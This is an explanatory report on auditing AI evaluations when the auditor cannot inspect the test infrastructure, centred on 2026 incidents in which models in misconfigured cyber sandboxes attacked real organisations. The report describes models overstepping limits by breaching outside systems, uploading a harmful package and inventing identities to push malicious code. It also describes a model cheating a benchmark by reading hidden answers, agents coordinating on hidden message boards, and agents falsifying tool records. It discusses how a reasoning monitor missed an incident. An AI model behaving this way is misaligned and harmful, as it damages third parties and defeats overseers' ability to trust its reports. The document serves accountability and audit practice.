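# Relying on third-party AI audits when the auditor cannot inspect the evaluation infrastructure

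## What an auditor depends on when someone else runs the test

In third-party AI auditing, an organisation independent of an AI company checks the company's claims about the safety and security of its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of models, systems and the organisations that operate them. The word "evaluation" usually refers more narrowly to a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Such tests supply much of the evidence in an audit, but the auditor often neither runs them nor sees the machines they run on. In those cases, the auditor receives only a score and some account of how it was produced.

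Several parties have a part in that score. The developer is the company that built the model. An evaluation partner is an outside organisation that builds or runs evaluations for a developer, auditor or regulator. One example is the security company Irregular, which has its own test suite for long chains of attack (Irregular, *Introducing SOLVE+*). The auditor judges whether the developer's claims, including its evaluation results, are well founded. A regulator may act on the auditor's opinion, and the public usually sees a shortened version of it. An auditor relies on another party when they use that party's check as evidence without repeating it. An evidence gap exists when the result depends on a fact for which the auditor has only someone's word.

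Many such gaps lie in the evaluation infrastructure, meaning the machines, network, software, settings and procedures that produce the score. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines the term more broadly to include the funding and agreements that keep these resources available over time.

### One cyber evaluation, from model version to published score

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" and directed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. An auditor who cites these results when judging Anthropic's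 claims has not examined the simulated network or the software around the model, and depends on AISI for every part of the run.

Whoever runs the test first chooses a model version. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may give several of them the same name. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on the same simulated network. The earlier one solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37), but the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network that the earlier one had failed to complete. An auditor who knows only the model's name cannot tell which checkpoint's results apply.

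The prompt states the task and what the model may do. The harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools, records its actions and passes them to the scorer. In a long attack, the record of earlier steps outgrows what the model can hold at once, and some harnesses then replace the older steps with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on its cyber tests with compaction, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns that a harness without this feature would understate what such a model can do. The harness also controls what feedback the model gets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness in AISI's cyber tests showed the model whether it had completed the task but gave no sign of partial progress.

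The model acts inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. AISI's network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI does not claim that the model could break into a well-defended network. If the sandbox has an unintended route to the internet, the model may find a solution there, or may attack a real computer on the assumption that it is part of the exercise. In 2026, a wrong assumption of this sort went unnoticed in evaluations involving Irregular.

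AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), when performance was still rising. The research paper behind the test, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, reports that each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau. The average of 22 steps therefore applies only to that budget and is not an upper limit on the model's ability.

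Scoring was simple in this case because the scorer counts milestones, but elsewhere it requires judgement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. A reader given only one figure, without the scoring rule, could not tell how much the scoring had affected the result.

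The auditor also depends on whoever runs the test for the logs, including a transcript of each run, and for the decision about which runs to report. Results on *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of simulated networks for testing cyberattack ability, varied widely from one run to the next. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts, a batch of five attempts will fail entirely about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), so a developer that ran several batches and published one could truthfully report five failures. Leaving runs out is not always suspect. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, repeated every attempt in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes, and disclosed this. The auditor needs to know both how many runs were started and how many were included in the average.

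| Part of the run | One thing that can be wrong | Effect on the score | What the auditor would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The test used an earlier checkpoint or a low reasoning setting | Usually lower | The checkpoint's identifier and the settings for each run, matched against the released model |
| Prompt | The instructions leave permission unclear and the model refuses | Lower | The full prompt and a count of refusals |
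| Harness | The software drops earlier steps in long runs | Lower | The harness code and version, and a comparison run with compaction |
| Sandbox and network boundary | The model can reach the internet and finds a solution | Higher | Network rules and a capture of outgoing traffic |
| Time and computing limits | The cap ends runs that are still making progress | Lower | Progress plotted against tokens, and the reason each run stopped |
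| Scorer | The scorer credits an answer copied from a hidden file | Higher | Scoring code and transcripts of the successful runs |
| Logs | The recorder cuts off long runs | None directly, but it hides other errors | A completion marker for every log |
| Choice of runs | The publisher leaves out inconvenient runs as technical failures | Either | A list of all runs started, with reasons for each exclusion |

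In a test for a dangerous capability, a low score is reassuring, so the developer has good reason to search for faults that make its model look more dangerous than it is, and less reason to search for faults that hide a capability. An auditor with limited time should therefore first check the version, the harness and the computing limits, where faults can hide a capability. The developer's incentives reverse on a benchmark that doubles as advertising.

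### Access to the model and access to the infrastructure

An auditor can know a model well but know little about the systems around it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final checkpoint, a second version described as "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's own servers. METR relied on answers to a questionnaire for much of what happened inside OpenAI. It could not establish whether future models were simply learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, and it believes that doing so would require deep access to internal systems. A smaller problem is that a model's replies through an API do not prove which checkpoint produced them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on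 the model itself, and that a test of the finished model cannot reveal them.

The developer can also withhold information from the auditor, though the known case is milder. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. Six researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), but Anthropic staff are not allowed to share details of the models' architecture with them.

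Controlling the design of a test does not give an auditor either form of access. In a joint exercise of government AI institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya's institute ran any of the models. The Kenyan researchers could vouch for their tasks, but they would have had to rely on their partners for information about the machines and settings used to produce the scores.

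### Four grades of evidence

An auditor can have several kinds of evidence for a fact about the infrastructure, such as that the sandbox had no route to the internet. The evidence may be a statement from an engineer, a document such as a network diagram from the developer, or a record such as a capture of the traffic during the test. The auditor may also examine the machine directly by trying to connect from it, or repeat the test on equipment the auditor controls.

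Auditors currently rely on company statements more than readers may suppose. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers raised METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR explained in an online comment that the organisation had redacted the checklist's specific wording, but that no redaction affected its conclusions. The wording was not public, so outside readers could not judge the questions for themselves. Working on site does not remove this reliance on statements. OpenAI told NPR that its new on-site assessors can obtain official statements about things they learn informally, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An assessor who hears about a fault in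 conversation may therefore receive a company statement about it instead of inspecting it.

A document is more specific than a statement and easier to hold someone to, but it describes what the engineers intended. A record comes from the run itself, but someone may have altered it, or it may be incomplete. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) insist on distinguishing these two problems. They cite a register of 3,413 public addresses in which 74 readings had stopped at exactly the instrument's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A digital signature on such a reading would be genuine even though the reading covered only the first part of the material.

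Direct examination is the strongest of the four, but an auditor who repeats a test on the developer's own harness will reproduce any fault in that harness. The two scores then agree because they share the same defect, which is known as a common-cause failure.

The value of any grade of evidence also depends on what the auditor is guarding against. An honest error leaves traces that nobody has tried to hide, so reading twenty transcripts will probably expose a scorer that credits copied answers. The same reading offers little protection against a developer that wrote or edited the transcripts. Likewise, rerunning the test through the API will reveal an unstable result, but a deceptive developer could direct the auditor's requests to a different checkpoint. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. Logs that the developer controls may withstand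 interference by the AI model under test, but not by the developer. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, only the highest level of assurance can rule out material deception by the company, and they consider that level not yet feasible.

Checking the logs therefore gives an auditor much better evidence about mistakes in the test than about the honesty of whoever ran it. This does not imply that deception is common.

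### Why developers and partners refuse inspection

Companies often have legitimate reasons for withholding information. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the terms of Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI allow OpenAI to withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Infeasibility is the hardest of these grounds for an outsider to check, because the evidence for it usually lies in the systems the outsider isn't allowed to see.

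If an evaluation partner built the sandbox, the developer may have no right to open it to an auditor, and the partner has its own secrets and other clients to protect. The tests are also expensive to run. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network, at 100 million tokens each, can use a billion tokens for one model on one test, not counting the work of reading the transcripts. If the machines are in another country, an auditor may also lack the legal powers it would have at home.

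Some auditors are refused access because nobody has yet built a secure way to provide it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes some tension between scrutiny, security and efficiency, but also notes that developers and auditors have not put in place all the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible.

### Which assessments rest on the developer's own set-up

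In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published a report that sorts third-party assessments by function: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The division is useful to an auditor because the three types depend on the developer's infrastructure to very different degrees.

Confirmation examines how the developer carried out its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. It depends most on the developer's set-up. The assessor may repeat key tests, review the methods, or review the whole argument from the results to the safety claim. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a review of methods cannot catch faults that appear only when a test runs, and that documentation shows the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation. Repeating tests could catch such faults, but may be infeasible if the developer cannot securely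 share its infrastructure. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a current example of confirmation, a six-week project in which staff of Transluce, a research organisation, will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations on site.

In a robustness assessment, the outside assessor applies its own methods, as AISI did with its simulated network. The assessor usually brings the tasks and the scorer, and sometimes the harness and sandbox, so it controls most of the items in the table above. It still depends on the developer for the model, with the version, settings and safeguards that the developer chose to provide.

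Supplementation means that outside experts provide skills or capacity the developer lacks, for instance when biosecurity specialists design a test for internal use. Their expertise is a reason to trust the choice of questions. If the developer then runs the test on its own machines, their involvement is no evidence about the harness, the limits or the selection of runs, even if a published report names the specialists beside the score.

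## How a wrong assumption about the test environment went unnoticed in 2026

Irregular builds simulated company networks in which AI models attempt cyberattacks, so that developers can judge how dangerous a model is before releasing it. In the first seven months of 2026, some of these networks were connected to the internet, although the developers believed they were closed. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used the connection to break into real organisations' systems. None of the companies has reported noticing this before late July.

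The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine on the network. The instructions don't specify a method, and the designers make the fictional companies look realistic.

### What the developers and Irregular have disclosed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, is the fullest early account. It covers three incidents in six runs. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its simulated target, a fictional company, and attacked a real company whose website had the same name. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software registry. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model then entered the systems of a security company that owned one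 of them. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

In early September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems. The same partner had built all four tests. Anthropic also revised its account of the Opus 4.7 incident. In July it had written that the model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It now added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

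OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website that shared a name with the fictional target, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI did not say which model it was or when the test took place. Meta confirmed a similar incident to CNN on 5 August, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. The company said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's Muse Spark model access to the internet, and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. According to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor în care modele AI*, a Romanian summary of CNBC's reporting, Meta learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full retrospective.

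Google knew by the end of July that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, but it said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report of the incidents. Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president for security, said the model stopped in all three cases, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which cites The Guardian. Google had considered an announcement unnecessary because the model caused the companies no damage, and it said it had made sure they were notified. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue.

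On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A week later it published an unsigned post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. At a conference in London on 3 November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg.

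| Date in 2026 | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems during a test | Anthropic, in September |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July takes place | Anthropic |
| May | Gemini enters the systems of three companies | Google, through Antena 3 |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its transcripts and stops all its cyber evaluations | Anthropic |
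| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations | Anthropic |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notifies Google | Antena 3 |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account | Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account | OpenAI |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident | Willison |
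| 7 August | Irregular declines to say whether other clients were affected | Martin |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its post-mortem | Irregular |
| Early September | Anthropic discloses the January incident and revises its explanation | Anthropic |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three incidents | Constantin |
| 3 November | Lahav says the isolation guards were set up wrongly | Bloomberg |

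The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a separate case. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, and it prompted Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a test environment run by OpenAI itself. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* found that Irregular was not involved, and OpenAI also describes the two matters as separate. Frenkel's New York Times article, *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, however, attributes that test to Irregular as well.

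### How the assumption passed from one party to the next

Anthropic incorrectly wrote in the prompt that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. Whether this was true depended on Irregular's network, so Anthropic relied on Irregular for the accuracy of its own instructions. Anthropic says that neither side knew of the misconfiguration until the review in late July, about six months after the January run.

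Irregular relied on its configuration, but Lahav said in November that the isolation guards "were not set up as they were intended" for these tests. An auditor who had asked for a network diagram in the spring would probably have received one drawn in good faith that showed the intended guards, and formed the same wrong belief as the engineers.

The working conditions also made the fault easy to miss. Irregular says that it runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, typically with 48 to 72 hours to deliver the results. Each of the seven Claude runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The trouble usually began late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps, so a reviewer who read only the opening of a transcript would have seen an ordinary exercise.

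Anthropic describes the cause as both a "misunderstanding" with its partner and a "misconfiguration", and Lahav used both ideas in one sentence in November. In a misconfiguration, both sides want a closed network and someone sets it up wrongly, which an auditor could catch by checking the settings against Irregular's own design. In a misunderstanding, one side may have opened the network on purpose while the other wrote a prompt for a closed one, and an auditor would find this only by comparing Irregular's design with the developer's prompt. Irregular's post-mortem is consistent with either explanation. In it, Irregular argues that some realistic tests need controlled internet access and promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up with customers.

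The model could also have noticed the fault, since it was the only participant that saw every response from the outside systems. Anthropic first said that the models took real systems for part of the exercise because the prompt described them that way. In September it withdrew much of this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The harm still depended on the open connection, but the false sentence in the prompt does not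 fully explain the models' behaviour.

The same assumption could also mislead a check on the model. Anthropic later tested monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This is a common-cause failure. The monitor was not an independent check, because it relied on the model it was checking to establish whether the environment was real.

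The victims did not raise the alarm either. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. The software registry's automatic defences removed the Mythos 5 package after about an hour, but the removal did not alert Anthropic or Irregular to the open connection.

Where the four developers had used Irregular's environment for their cyber evaluations, their descriptions of the tests all depended on that one company's network settings. If a regulator had compared the published results of all four in June and found each test described as isolated, the agreement would have looked reassuring, but the descriptions of tests run in that environment would not have independently confirmed one another.

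### What the open connection did to the scores

These tests were meant to produce measurements, but the public accounts deal almost entirely with the intrusions. None of the four developers appears to have said how the affected runs were scored, whether it withdrew or recalculated any result, or whether Irregular repeated the tests on a closed network.

The seven runs that ended in an intrusion would barely move an average taken over thousands. But a model could also have used the open connection in less visible ways, such as looking up documentation or downloading a tool, which would have raised its score without harming anyone. Neither Irregular nor its clients have published the number of runs in which the connection was open, which matters more for the scores than the number that ended in an attack.

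A separate case from the same summer shows how unintended network access can inflate a score. The testing firm Frontier Security evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with benchmark software from AISI. ComplexDiscovery reports that a network rule meant for package maintenance let the model reach the code-hosting site GitHub, and that the model copied the benchmark from there and read the answers instead of solving the task.

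The Irregular tests may also have understated what the models could do. In two of the three incidents that Anthropic first described, the model looked outside the test environment after having trouble reaching the simulated target. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release testing had never included a cyber exercise with mixed signs of realism and no intended solution within its scope, which suggests that at least one of Irregular's exercises could not be solved as configured. A model that fails an impossible task gets a low score however capable it is. In a test for dangerous capabilities, understating them is the more worrying error because it makes the model look safer.

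Irregular usually tests a new model alongside an older one for comparison. A fault common to both tests would cancel out only if both models made equal use of the connection. Anthropic's models behaved quite differently once they were outside the test environment, so the fault could distort even a ranking of the models.

An auditor cannot make the results valid by relabelling them as coming from a test with internet access. A model that knows it has a connection can plan to use it from the start, as a human attacker would, while one told it has none may never try or may discover the connection only after many hours. These scores therefore measure how a model performs when it has internet access but has been told it doesn't, which nobody intended to test.

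### What outsiders still cannot check

Irregular has not published a total, but the developers' own figures add up to at least nine incidents: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta. The number of victims could be smaller, because Irregular says models from several customers attacked the same real domain, or larger, because Anthropic says the January run broke into "third parties" but doesn't say how many.

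The list of affected clients is also uncertain. Irregular said in August that it had timed its post-mortem to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not commented publicly, although Irregular had told Google about its incidents more than two weeks earlier. Either Irregular did not count Google as a relevant customer or the statement was wrong. Readers who believed the statement would have concluded that three developers were involved. Google was a fourth, and nothing published since rules out a fifth.

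The public accounts do not identify the misconfigured setting, the machines it applied to or the date of the mistake. Without these details, an auditor cannot work out which earlier results the fault affected, or look for the same mistake at another testing company. The accounts also differ on how many tests had the fault. Irregular says that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Both statements could be true if Irregular uses "scenario" to mean an entire family of exercises, but the company has not said so.

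Accounts also differ on who told whom. Anthropic says that it found the problem itself and notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told CNBC that Anthropic had raised the issue first. However, Antena 3, citing The Guardian, reports that Irregular alerted Google after discovering that an OpenAI model had entered Hugging Face, and does not mention Anthropic's warning. Constantin writes that Irregular informed all four developers, including Anthropic. The dated statements fit together best if Anthropic warned Irregular on the 27th and Irregular then checked its other clients' runs and contacted OpenAI on the 29th, and Google and Meta at about the same time. This is an inference, because no one has published the messages.

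Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on Thursday 23 July and told Irregular the following Monday. The order matters because several developers were using the same test environment. The companies have not said whether other developers' models were running in the faulty environment during those four days.

Responsibility is equally hard to establish. ComplexDiscovery points out that the contracts are not public, so an outsider cannot tell whether Irregular, the developer or neither had agreed to test the isolation before each run.

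### Irregular's replies and its critics

Irregular's main reply is that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which it fixed before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. It says that the models did not break out of a sandbox, that the real website lacked common security measures, and that most advanced models could easily have exploited it. It found no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems. Lahav said in November that the repair was "very straightforward" and was made the same day. He must have meant the day of the discovery, since the January run took place half a year earlier.

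The critics in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* object mostly to what Irregular left out. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a shared root cause does not make several incidents one incident. His objection is sound, because Anthropic's accounts describe different models attacking different organisations after different exercises. Woodward also said Irregular contradicted itself by claiming there was one issue and later referring to many incidents at multiple organisations. This objection is weaker, because the later passage is about internet access in general and may include the cases at Hugging Face and AISI.

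Woodward's most useful criticism concerns the clash of names. Irregular attributes it to human oversight, but also says the real domain was not widely known, and elsewhere warns that new domains can appear after a test has been written. Irregular has not said which explanation applies, and they call for different remedies. If someone skipped or botched the background check, Irregular needs a better procedure. If the domain was too obscure to find, a more careful search might still miss it. Irregular proposes rechecking names before each run, which directly addresses only the possibility that the domain became relevant later.

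Irregular's statement about its customers' systems is also little reassurance, because its customers are the AI developers and the breached systems belonged to others. The Record reported that the post-mortem did not say whether affected third parties had been notified. The post on Irregular's site does say whether they were, but it gives no dates and does not identify the parties. Woodward concluded that an outside reader could not falsify anything in the post. This is nearly right, although Anthropic's account makes it possible to challenge the claim about a single scenario.

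Irregular argues that ordinary security tools flag almost everything in a cyber evaluation, because the evaluation fills its logs with suspicious activity by design. It says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied that Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before offering testing services. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were less severe in public and that both said they would continue to work with the company.

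Irregular also defends using the internet in tests, arguing that real attackers use it and that a threat scenario without it is less realistic, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. This is a reasonable argument for tests planned with internet access, but it does not excuse these tests, in which the models had been told that they had no connection.

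### A test with deliberate internet access

AISI had its own incident in the same week that Anthropic found the fault. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

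The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. In the Irregular case, about six months passed between the first known incident and its discovery. AISI probably noticed sooner partly because one organisation controlled both the network and the alarm, and because its staff already knew the connection was open and so did not assume that outside traffic was impossible.

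AISI still made mistakes. The alert came from general security monitoring, not from anything built to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Willison was surprised that the agents had run without any network sandboxing. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, so AISI's own test contained a wrong assumption too, though a different one.

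The report is much more useful to an outsider than Irregular's post-mortem because it gives the number of runs, the models involved and the number of runs that went wrong. From those numbers, a reader can calculate that about one run in 12 led to unsanctioned action, as did about one in five of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. These rates cannot be compared with Irregular's figure of fewer than one in 10,000, because Irregular has not said how many of its simulations had an open connection, which models they used or how thoroughly anyone searched them. If most of the simulations were properly closed, they could not have produced an incident, and counting them makes the rate look smaller. AISI's numbers are also self-reported, although the institute has said it intends to have METR review the incident independently.

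### Checks that would have exposed the fault earlier

Anthropic says three checks could have revealed the problem sooner: validating every path to the internet before the evaluations began, monitoring the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards. It says both companies could have done more, and it has since set requirements for partners that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

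Validating the network paths is the simplest check. Before a run, someone tries to reach an outside address from each machine the model can use. If any attempt succeeds on a network that should be closed, the run does not start. This tests the actual network rather than a description of it, and nobody has to read a transcript or guess what the model believes. One attempt per machine is not enough, because a machine may block one kind of traffic and allow another, and settings change between runs. The tester also needs a written statement of what should be reachable. If Irregular's engineers had thought a particular test was supposed to have internet access, a successful connection would have looked normal.

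Real-time monitoring could have stopped a run after the connection had opened. Irregular argues that attacks are hard to pick out among other attacks. That argument is strong for a test like AISI's, where some outside traffic is legitimate. It is much weaker for a closed test, where any successful connection to a public address means that the isolation has failed, so the monitor does not need to judge whether an action is malicious. Specialists quoted by StartupCafe similarly said that if real websites were not part of the test, someone should have monitored the outside traffic and stopped the experiment immediately.

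Anthropic also suggests that a clearer prompt might have prevented the intrusions, for example by stating which systems were in scope. AISI's experience is a reason not to depend on this. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet, and some still went beyond the simulated network. A better prompt also would not have revealed that the connection was open.

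Reviewing the records afterwards can find a fault that the other checks missed, but only after any damage has occurred. Network logs are better suited to this than transcripts because they record where the traffic went, regardless of what the model wrote. A transcript review can also miss an incident if the relevant transcripts aren't included. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed the January incident for this reason.

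## Logs and transcripts supplied by the company under audit

An auditor who cannot examine the machines usually works from records the company hands over, such as transcripts, network logs and tables of scores. Before relying on them, the auditor needs to know whether they are complete and authentic, and who chose them. A complete record covers every step of every run. An authentic record matches what happened, and nobody has altered it since. Selection matters even when each transcript is authentic and whole, because a company can hand over only the least alarming ones.

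In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both assembled records of this kind after their models attacked real organisations. Both companies left relevant material out of their first sets, and nothing published suggests that either did so on purpose.

### How Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts

In late July, Anthropic searched 141,006 transcripts of runs in which it believed internet access had been possible, looking for cases in which a model had connected. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, the company relied on AI agents to do the search because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and the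 January incident was among them.

Anthropic found this gap itself while preparing files for METR, probably because that work requires a company to establish what records it holds, whereas a search for problems starts where the company expects them to be. An auditor who had received all 141,006 transcripts in early August would have had a genuine record with an entire incident missing.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, from subagents (helpers to which a model delegates part of a task), and from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic first searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or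 about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the search, but four is a small number. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). The first stage could flag a transcript only if its text contained some sign of the connection. The result also does not cover milder uses of the connection, which an auditor would need to know about to judge whether the scores are sound.

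METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, whom Anthropic will allow to share confidential information. The wider period matters because transcripts from around the first three incidents, the earliest of which took place in April, would not have included the January run. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the parties can extend it. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November. METR published a major report on Anthropic the next day, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the hacking investigation. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by 10 November.

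### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber test with tens of thousands of AI agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the agents' conduct. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

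OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. The investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the date limits kept both out of the investigation.

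The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They received a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. This selection over-represents agents that took part in the attack, so the investigators could not use it to estimate what share of the agents on the message board joined in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, selected by a much simpler rule, which required that the agent had run during the incident and that its transcript contained the location of the message board. An outsider can understand this rule and look for cases it would miss.

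The investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript step that had produced each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. However, many transcripts had gaps, and the investigators estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of what the agents had done there. With a sample of 100, an estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The test also could not detect messages that agents had exchanged elsewhere, and the investigators found evidence of some such messages.

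OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. But about 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that the agents had falsified. A company can therefore vouch for its files in good faith and still supply false records.

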